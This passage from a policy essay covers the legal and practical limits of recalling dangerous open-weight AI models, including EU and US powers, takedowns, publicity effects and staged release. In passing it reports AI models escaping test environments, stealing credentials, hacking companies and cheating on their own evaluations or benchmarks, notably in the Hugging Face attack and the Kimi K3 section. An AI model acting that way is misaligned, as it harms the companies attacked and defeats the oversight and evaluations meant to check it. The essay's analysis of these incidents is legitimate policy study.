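Article 93 contains no exemption for open-weight models, and a developer that gives a model away is still a provider. Elsewhere, the Act exempts developers of freely licensed models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

If the Commission requested the recall of an open-weight model that people had been downloading for months, the developer could delete its own pages on every site, end its agreements with cloud companies that run the model, ask hosts to remove other people's copies, and tell businesses it knows have copies to stop using them. It couldn't identify most of the people who had downloaded the file, let alone make them delete it. A developer that had done everything possible would have a good defense against a fine for negligence, but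 no court seems to have considered the question.

The Commission would also have trouble using Article 93 against people who spread altered copies. Under its July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The accounts that repackage most of these models would therefore probably not be providers, and the Commission would have to rely on hosting platforms to remove their uploads.

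### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

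In September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act gave it any means to respond. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

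These are favorable cases for a regulator because both companies are easy to find and can switch off their hosted models. They will therefore provide little evidence about whether the Commission could recall open weights.

Slow enforcement may be a bigger problem than a lack of authority. When a national regulator asks the AI Office to act against a product it supervises, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It must also send a company its preliminary findings before finding that the company has broken the rules. According to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. Copying can be much faster, as when people reposted WizardLM-2 within hours. An order will usually come too late to prevent the first copies, so it is mainly useful for making copies harder to find later.

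### The ban on nudification systems and what hosts must do

On December 2, 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such material. It also does so if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce without significant technical modification. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

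The second condition could cover many general image editors. Most of the models that AI Forensics tested in June complied with a plain request to undress someone, so their providers would now find it hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable. It is less likely to cover a developer whose image model produces such pictures only after someone else has retrained it.

The amendment's introductory text calls for corrective measures when people get around the safeguards. These measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. This limit seems to reflect that a developer can do less about downloaded copies than about a website it runs.

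The ban doesn't name hosting platforms. A platform that offers its own nudification tool counts as a provider. For tools that other people upload, its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A host has no general duty to search for illegal content, but it may become liable if it learns of such content and doesn't act quickly. A system that the AI Act bans is probably illegal content, so Hugging Face would take a legal risk by ignoring a well-documented report about a nudification Space. It is less clear whether the ban covers a bare file of weights, because it applies to AI "systems" and weights need other software to run. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

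A 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks also lets regulators order hosts to remove online content about a seriously dangerous product when nothing else works. If that fails, they can have internet companies restrict access to the site. The July amendment gave the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises. Nobody seems to have used these powers on a page offering an AI model.

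Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) think the rules for hosts are too weak. For *Targeted and Ignored*, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They write that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want hosts, app stores and payment companies to be required to check whom they serve.

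Even perfect enforcement would not undo earlier harm. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that banning a system doesn't remove the material it has already produced.

### Model-deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

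In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a similar case about a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

These orders go further than most dataset withdrawals, which leave trained models in use. They worked on companies that had not released their models. An order binds only the company it names, so if Everalbum had published its weights, it could have deleted its own files, but other people's copies would have remained.

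An order can also require a company to tell others to delete the material, if the company knows who has it. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties to delete theirs. A developer of open weights has no such list of recipients.

The FTC's legal grounds were deception, unfair practices and violations of children's privacy. An honest company could train a very dangerous model on lawful data without giving the FTC any of these grounds. No general US law seems to let an agency recall a model simply because it is dangerous.

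### Copyright notices

Copyright law is often the quickest legal tool for removing a copy in the United States. A copyright owner sends the host a notice, and the host protects itself from liability by removing the file promptly. The owner doesn't have to go to court first or prove that the file is dangerous. Rights holders can also target datasets this way. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got Books3, a collection of pirated books used to train language models, removed from the site that hosted it, though copies remained available elsewhere.

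A developer can use such a notice only if it owns a copyright that the uploader has infringed, so notices work better for restrictively licensed models like LLaMA than for VibeVoice. Whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights is also unsettled, because US copyright protects works by human authors and a training program calculates the weights automatically. Hosts have usually complied without contesting the copyright, but an uploader with a good lawyer might contest it.

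A regulator or safety researcher who doesn't own the copyright can't send a valid takedown notice, however dangerous the model is. A developer that expects to need takedown notices should choose a restrictive license before release.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, published a report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then, or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became serious enough. The NTIA judged the models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology.

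This was a reasonable way to avoid banning useful models on speculation, but monitoring can't retrieve a model that is already public, even if it shows that the next one needs restrictions. Open models have also become much more capable since 2024, so waiting for proof of harm is riskier than it was then.

Government review of open-weight models before release, which was under debate in 2026, would avoid this problem. But it would delay harmless models, give officials power over what researchers may publish, and not cover developers in countries without a similar rule. Its value depends on whether reviewers could recognize a dangerous model, which is difficult when other people can retrain it after release.

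### How recalls of physical products differ

Physical product recalls can work well. After some of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire in 2016, the company offered refunds and exchanges, contacted owners through the phones, and sent out software that limited or prevented charging. By January 2017 it had recovered about 96% of the Note 7s.

At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled consumer products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products were still in warehouses and shops. Recalling a model may likewise work better on copies held by hosts and cloud companies than on copies users have already downloaded.

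Samsung had several advantages in recalling its phones that a developer of open weights lacks. It could reach its customers and disable their phones remotely, and a customer who returned a phone no longer had it, whereas someone who returns a file can keep a copy. Phone owners also had reasons to cooperate, because they were the people most likely to get burned and could get a refund. Somebody who uses a model to attack others bears little of the danger and has usually paid nothing for the model, so neither the danger nor a refund would motivate them to cooperate.

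### The case for and against legal recall

The best argument for legal recall is that most organizations obey the law. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, but would presumably have stopped if a regulator had ordered it to. Compliance matters most for very large models, which few people can run at home. If cloud companies stop offering such a model, many users lose access even though the weights are still online.

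A binding order can also make existing holders stop, which a developer's withdrawal generally can't. Let c be the share of current holders (H) who obey. The earlier formula for the reduction in use, with F later users and a share q of them finding another copy, becomes

R = (cH + F(1 − q)) / (H + F)

In the earlier example, a recall that current holders ignored reduced use by 36% among ordinary users and 4.5% among determined misusers. If an order makes half the ordinary holders stop and lowers q from 0.6 to 0.3, the reduction rises to 68%. Among misusers, an order might stop no current holders and lower q only from 0.95 to 0.9, which would raise the reduction to 9%. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the law adds most where people were already fairly cooperative.

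The most serious practical objection to recall orders is that copies can remain abroad. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it can't make a Chinese website delete it. In 2013 the US State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its design files for a 3D-printed gun. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies were soon on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

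Free speech protections are another obstacle, especially in the United States, where appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression. It is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which don't explain anything to a human reader. A court would probably be more willing to accept a narrow order about one demonstrably dangerous model than a general power to suppress research.

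An order can also take a model away from people working on defenses, but lawmakers can write exceptions for them. The EU's ban on systems that generate child abuse material allows for authorized testing and criminal investigations where national law permits them. A recall order could let approved laboratories keep their copies if the regulator decides who qualifies before the order takes effect.

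## Carrying out a recall: speed, publicity and costs

There is no standard procedure for recalling a dangerous AI artifact. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and proposes tested playbooks for developers, users and regulators. A reasonable order for a recall is:

1. Confirm the hazard.
2. Estimate how many copies exist and who holds them.
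3. Decide the goal.
4. Remove the official copy.
5. Contact hosts, redistributors and commercial providers.
6. Tell the people who can defend against the misuse.
7. Publish a notice.
8. Measure residual use.

Some steps can overlap, and in an obvious emergency the developer should remove the official copy first. One person should stay responsible throughout, because the last step is easy to neglect once the files are gone. *AI Debris* (2026), which includes a checklist for withdrawing failed AI systems, recommends naming an officer who remains accountable for the risk after the withdrawal.

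### Confirming the hazard and counting the copies

Checking a reported danger before issuing a recall prevents needless recalls. The report may be mistaken, or a dozen other models may be able to do the same thing, in which case a recall would achieve little. But people keep downloading during the check. Suppose that, without a recall, 40% of users would get their copy in the first week, and that 60% of the people who come after a recall find a copy elsewhere. An immediate recall would reduce use by 40%, but a recall a week later would reduce it by only 24%.

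A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by pausing downloads while it investigates. If the alarm is false, the developer can restore the files, and users will have lost a few days of access. Before pausing, it should save anything that may disappear with the page, including download figures, file fingerprints and the list of known derivatives.

Counting copies shows whether a recall is still feasible. If five identifiable laboratories have the weights, phoning each one may be enough, but if thousands of people have them, the developer should expect a recall to achieve much less. No count will be complete, and waiting for a thorough one takes time the developer needs for removing copies.

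The count of copies should cover more than one kind of site. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied malicious copies of software modules written in the programming language Go. Programmers often get Go modules through a proxy, a public service that keeps its own copies so that old programs continue to work. The researchers found 2,289 malicious versions on the proxy, 83% of which their earlier manual search of GitHub had missed.

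Two searches can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. If the first finds n₁ copies, the second finds n₂, and m copies appear in both, the total is approximately

n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 40 copies and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is about 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and cover the same population. Popular copies tend to turn up in both, which makes the estimate too low. The method would not work for the Go modules, because many of the GitHub copies had never reached the proxy.

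The next step is to decide whether the recall should stop new users, stop existing ones or warn everybody. The choice matters mainly because stopping new users may be best done quietly, while the other two goals require communication. A goal set early may have to change if the facts do, for instance if a journalist finds out about the hazard. A developer should also avoid publicly promising something it can't achieve, such as making all misuse impossible.

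### Removing copies and warning defenders

Removing the official copy is quick, needs nobody's permission, and closes the source that most newcomers would try first. The main disadvantage is that people who still want the artifact will turn to copies from strangers, which may lack the original safeguards or contain malware. Deleting the whole page also removes the license and the safety instructions, so it is better to delete only the files.

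The developer should contact other suppliers at the same time. Commercial providers come first, since they can cut off all their users at once, followed by model libraries and the few redistributors that supply a large share of the compressed copies. Bae and Yagemann's study shows why contacting one host is not enough. In June 2025, 74 of the malicious modules had already disappeared from GitHub, and a month later the proxy was still supplying all 74. (Of 1,586 that had disappeared by August, the proxy had supplied at least 1,577 in July. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not check the proxy again after August.)

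Asking for help worked fairly well for Bae and Yagemann. After they reported the malware they had found, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. But hardly anybody wants to keep malware available, and hosts may be slower to remove a popular model that most people use harmlessly.

Every request also makes another person aware of the hazard, and an annoyed redistributor may publish the request. Requests should therefore go through private channels and contain file names and fingerprints, but no details of how to misuse the artifact. Legal threats are a last resort. *Exploring the Streisand effect*, a forum essay, observes that suppression typically backfires when a powerful and heavy-handed party goes after a sympathetic underdog with access to the media. A large AI company threatening a hobbyist would fit that description.

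An overbroad demand can also make a host less cooperative next time. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the US recording industry's trade association sent it a legal notice. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) recounts the uproar that followed. GitHub restored the program after its maintainer changed some tests that used copyrighted videos, and GitHub introduced stricter checks on such notices. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest them, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Developers who object still have to identify themselves, so an anonymous developer may accept an unjustified removal.

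The developer should usually tell defenders about a recall before telling the public. If a model can exploit a flaw in a particular program, the program's maker needs time to fix the flaw before a public notice attracts attackers. Any defender told early may leak the information, so the developer should start with those who can act on it. When the people at risk are members of the public, as with voice impersonation, only a public notice can reach them.

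### Whether to announce the recall

A public notice is the only way to reach responsible users whom the developer can't identify. Everyone else who reads it also learns that the artifact exists and that somebody considers it powerful enough to be dangerous.

People call this second result the Streisand effect. In 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from an environmental activist's website. She lost, and the media coverage brought the site more than a million visitors, according to *Censorship is Futile* (2014). Such anecdotes are a poor guide to how often suppression backfires, because people rarely hear about the attempts that succeed.

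Studies of book bans in American schools and libraries give a better idea of how bans affect demand. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compared library loans of banned books with loans of similar books before and after the bans. In the six months after the first ban, loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans of the other 443 banned titles in the data showed no detectable change.

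Publicity seems to explain the difference. Among the 25 titles, loans rose by about 25% for those that attracted a lot of attention on Twitter after the ban, and hardly changed for the less visible ones. The whole increase came from books by less established authors, probably because many readers had not heard of these books before. Loans also rose in states without bans.

A second team found that state and national interest in the banned books was "largely unaffected", according to the abstract quoted in beSpacific's *Book bans in political context*. The team measured interest by Google searches and book sales, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*. Spoon, Langrock and colleagues (2023), presenting the research, reported no evidence at the national level of either backlash or successful censorship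 of individual books. The two teams' results are compatible because most bans get little attention and change little, while a few become famous and increase demand.

The book bans differed from a recall because the books stayed on sale and in most libraries, so anyone who became curious could easily get one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results don't show what a nationwide ban would do. If a developer and the main hosts have removed most copies of a model, a curious person may look for it and give up.

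China's blocking of Instagram is closer to a recall in this respect, because it made access harder for everyone in mainland China. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) collected public Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China before and after the block on September 29, 2014. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53% of the previous number. The block did not attract new users to Instagram, so there was no Streisand effect. The people who kept posting tended to be those who had received the most likes and comments.

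People could keep using Instagram only through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China. Many of its new users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. A model recall could have a similar effect if people who join a private archive to get one model discover many others there.

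The 2022 campaign against Kiwi Farms, an online harassment forum, brought a surge of attention to the site but also a lasting fall in its use. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the forum's posts and web traffic. When Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, dropped it on September 3, worldwide search interest rose sevenfold. Web traffic also jumped, but only for a few days. Other companies then cut off the site too, and it was offline for about a week in September and another in October. By the end of the year it was stable again, with about half its former activity.

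Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly, so the fall was probably not part of a general decline. The publicity also attracted newcomers, whose posts became increasingly toxic over their first few weeks. This is a bad sign for recalls, because a danger warning may attract people who are worse than the average user. Cutting off hosts also probably does more damage to a forum than to a downloaded model, because a forum needs working servers and other members and the model doesn't.

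These studies suggest that an obscure removal will probably stay obscure, and that a famous one can attract people who can easily find copies. They also support contacting the main hosts before publishing the notice. If the surge of interest lasts only a few days, it helps to remove the most prominent copies before it starts. But once the hazard is in the news, withholding the notice mostly keeps responsible users uninformed.

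### Adding publicity to the formula

Let S be the number of people who obtain and use the artifact only because of publicity about the recall. As before, H is the number of current holders who keep using it, F is the number who would have obtained it later, and q is the share of those who find another copy. The proportional reduction in use becomes

R = [F(1 − q) − S] / (H + F)

In the invented example of determined misusers, H = 10, F = 90 and q = 0.95, so the recall stops 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 people. If publicity attracts 10 others, R = (4.5 − 10) / 100 = −0.055, and use rises by 5.5%. The recall does more harm than good in this group if publicity attracts five or more people.

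A notice can also persuade some current holders to stop, and their number counts as a benefit in the formula. The table compares a quiet recall with an announced one, again using invented numbers.

| | Ordinary users | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Users without the recall (H + F) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Newcomers the recall stops, F(1 − q) | 3,600 | 4.5 |
| Current holders who stop because of the notice | 300 | 0 |
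| People drawn in by publicity (S) | 200 | 10 |
| Change in use, quiet recall | −36% | −4.5% |
| Change in use, announced recall | −37% | +5.5% |

With these numbers, the announcement is a bad idea because it increases misuse and barely affects ordinary users. It would be a better idea if the artifact endangered its own users, as a faulty medical model does, because most holders would then want to stop using it. It would also make sense if misusers already knew about the artifact, so that S was close to zero, or if the people at risk needed a warning to protect themselves.

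Nobody seems to have measured S for an AI recall, so a developer has to guess it. If the danger is serious and few people know about the artifact, the developer can start by privately messaging known holders and keep a short notice ready in case the news gets out. The notice should name the affected versions, ask people to delete them, suggest a safer replacement and give a private contact address. It doesn't need to explain how the misuse works.

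### What legitimate users lose

People who were using the artifact responsibly are the most likely to obey a recall. In the quiet recall above, ordinary use falls by 36%, eight times the 4.5% fall in misuse. Assuming benefits and harms are proportional to use, the recall is worthwhile only if the total harm from misuse is more than eight times the total benefit to ordinary users.

Substitutes can change this calculation a great deal. If ordinary users switch to another model and lose only a tenth of the benefit, the harm need only exceed 0.8 times the benefit to justify a recall. But a recall prevents little harm if misusers can switch to a model that is just as useful to them.

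Some uses of a recalled model are hard to replace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that some research on how models work requires direct access to their weights, and that other scientists need the same model to check published results. Hospitals and companies may need to run a model on their own computers to keep data private, and people with unreliable internet connections may have no alternative. The framework's co-author Z.AI develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in stressing their benefits, but these losses are real. A developer can reduce them by letting approved researchers keep using an archived copy. That adds some risk of a leak, though not much if thousands of copies are already circulating.

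Recalling an open-weight model could deprive defenders of a useful tool. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, its staff turned to an open-weight model after hosted models blocked their requests. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several internal computer clusters.

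To analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands, but the hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

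Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later said, "We defended ourselves with an open model." His company makes money by hosting such models, as Stan notes, but the account is still good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they control. If a regulator had recalled GLM-5.2 and every similar model a month earlier, a law-abiding company would have had more trouble investigating. The recall wouldn't have affected the attackers, because they weren't using open weights.

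The case is weaker evidence against recalling one particular model, because another open model might have worked too. Providers of hosted models could also loosen restrictions for verified investigators. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a suitable model vetted and ready before an incident.

### When defense does more than recall

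Hugging Face also closed the two routes through which the malicious dataset had run code on its systems. This blocked the same attack regardless of who tried it or which model they used, which no recall could have done.

A recall reduces the number of people who can attempt some misuse, and a defense reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. If D is the proportional reduction in that chance, the share of the original harm that remains is roughly

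(1 − R)(1 − D)

Suppose a recall reduces misuse by 4.5% and a patch makes half of the remaining attempts fail. The patch alone would prevent 50% of the harm, and the two together would prevent about 52%. When copies are widespread and a good patch is available, most of the effort should go into the patch.

Defense is the better choice when the misuse depends on a specific weakness that somebody can fix quickly and completely. It also works against people who already have the artifact and against other tools that exploit the same weakness. But publishing a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, and some users will install it late or never.

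Recall deserves more effort when few copies exist and no good defense is available. For example, nobody can make people immune to a new toxin within a week, or stop strangers from making fake nude images of someone whose photographs are online. For many hazards, the sensible plan is to use a recall to slow casual misuse while defenders work on protections.

### Measuring residual use and recognizing failure

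Measuring a recall's progress helps the developer decide whether to continue, change its approach or stop. This takes staff time, and the results can be misleading if the developer looks only at its own page, where downloads fall to zero whatever happens elsewhere. Publishing a list of surviving copies would help people find them, so the developer should keep the results private until hosts have acted.

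Monitoring has to continue after an apparent success. The campaign to take down the Kiwi Farms forum produced nearly 900 tweets on its busiest early day, but fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks. One activist declared the forum dead and moved on. When the site came back, no one made a comparable effort to take it down again, and Vu and colleagues report that its traffic returned to the main address.

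A recall is probably failing if several of these things happen:

- New copies appear faster than hosts remove old ones.
- Downloads of mirrors and compressed versions rise by about as much as official downloads fell.
- Search interest stays high for weeks instead of fading within days.
- Someone publishes an index of hidden copies or simple instructions for finding them.
- New applications still use the artifact by default.
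- Major hosts or commercial providers refuse to act.
- Investigators trace an incident to a copy that someone obtained after the recall.

The first two signs are the most useful because a developer can check them every day. A single new mirror matters little if hardly anyone uses it, and a burst of searches right after the notice is normal. If copies are still multiplying after two or three weeks, sending more takedown requests will probably achieve less than helping defenders. The developer should still leave the notice up and keep the files off its own page, since both still deter some casual users and take almost no effort.

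## Staged release compared with recall

A developer that releases a model in stages can stop before the weights are public, while one that publishes everything at once can only attempt a recall. Under plausible assumptions, staged release prevents far more harm than a late recall, even if it misses half the hazards. It helps less when the stages are short, the weights leak, or a rival soon publishes an equivalent model. It also delays harmless models and lets the developer decide who benefits first.

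### The steps, and which ones a developer can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. A cautious open-weight release might go through these steps.

| Step | Who has access | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff and hired testers | What the model can do, including after deliberate attempts to make it dangerous | Yes, unless somebody steals the weights |
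| Selected users | Vetted partners, usually through the developer's servers | How specialists use it, and flaws the staff missed | Yes |
| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | Unexpected uses, ways around the safeguards, patterns of misuse | Yes, though users keep the output they already have |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, who receive the weights | What happens when people modify the model | Only if every recipient cooperates |
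| Open weights | Everyone | Only what public derivatives and reports of harm reveal | No |

Since control ends when the weights leave the developer's servers, gated download has more in common with open release than with hosted access.

Developers normally learn little from hosted access about what people will do once they can alter the model. They can learn some of this by offering a fine-tuning service, where customers train the model on their own data but never receive the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using such a service as a step toward open release would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse.

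### What a developer can take back

Undoing a hosted release can be very simple. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025, users had nothing to install or delete.

A provider can also switch a model off completely. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled all access late that day. Americans lost access too, apparently because Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic began restoring access worldwide after the government lifted the controls.

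No recall of open weights has come close to that. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts Mythos with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which is also good at finding software flaws but can't be switched off. But being able to switch models off also has a drawback, because every law-abiding customer lost the models at once under the June order.

Papers continue to cite hosted models after they are retired, as happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* found that 28.5% of all mentions of the retired models it covered were in papers published after the model's retirement. An investigator who used citations to check whether a shutdown had worked would therefore wrongly conclude that the model was still in use.

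Retirement also prevents other scientists from repeating the work. About 42% of the 8,931 model mentions in the study were of a model that its provider had retired before the paper came out or would retire within two years of publication.

### GPT-2

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

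OpenAI watched for misuse of the smaller models and gave outside researchers early access to the largest. It described the results in two updates, and they were mixed:

- **Credibility.** Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version.
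- **Extremist propaganda.** A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them.
- **Detection.** OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the largest model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.
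- **Actual misuse.** OpenAI found no strong evidence of any, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The detection target was so high because most text is written by people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 human ones, so most of the articles it flagged would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

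OpenAI released the full model even though the detection problem remained unsolved. None of its findings led it to cancel a stage, so the case shows that staged release is feasible but not that it prevented any harm. Because OpenAI published the weights at every stage, it could have withheld later models but could not have recalled the ones it had already released.

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model five times as large. The two Brown University students published their copy before the final stage of OpenAI's release. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had been released since August, and said it had kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

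Academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Yet the Grover team and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's example. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. A staged release can therefore delay more than one model if competitors copy it.

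### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave access to large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and later about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

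This differs from the GPT-2 release because outsiders never received any weights. Anthropic could end a partner's access at any time, and the June shutdown showed that it could end everyone's. The aim was also narrower. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same abilities soon, so it tried to give defenders a head start.

The head start probably lasted months. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyberattack tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

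In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It was well behind at writing working exploits, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Four months is long enough to fix many flaws in software that updates automatically, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and factories, much of which may never get an update.

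### What two weeks can reveal

Z.ai also staged the release of GLM-5.3, but much faster. It had trained the model to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks, gave selected security partners early access and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on risk management, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

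Z.ai found the danger in internal testing, before anyone outside the company had the model. The extra two weeks gave its partners time to look for flaws, but the safeguards Z.ai added in that time could not last, and by October Hugging Face was hosting versions of GLM-5.3 without them.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. On the day of the hosted launch, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4. Fixing a date in advance makes it harder to withhold the weights if testers find a problem, because the developer would have to break a public promise. There seems to be no public account of what Moonshot learned in the twelve days between the two releases.

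The release of the previous model, Kimi K3, gives a better idea of what testers can learn in such a short stage. Moonshot began hosting the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

In one week, the two institutes found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot then released the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

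The institutes also missed things, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In August, after the weights were out, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A fuller evaluation takes longer, and CAISI (2026) finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 too late to affect the release, 22 days after the weights came out.

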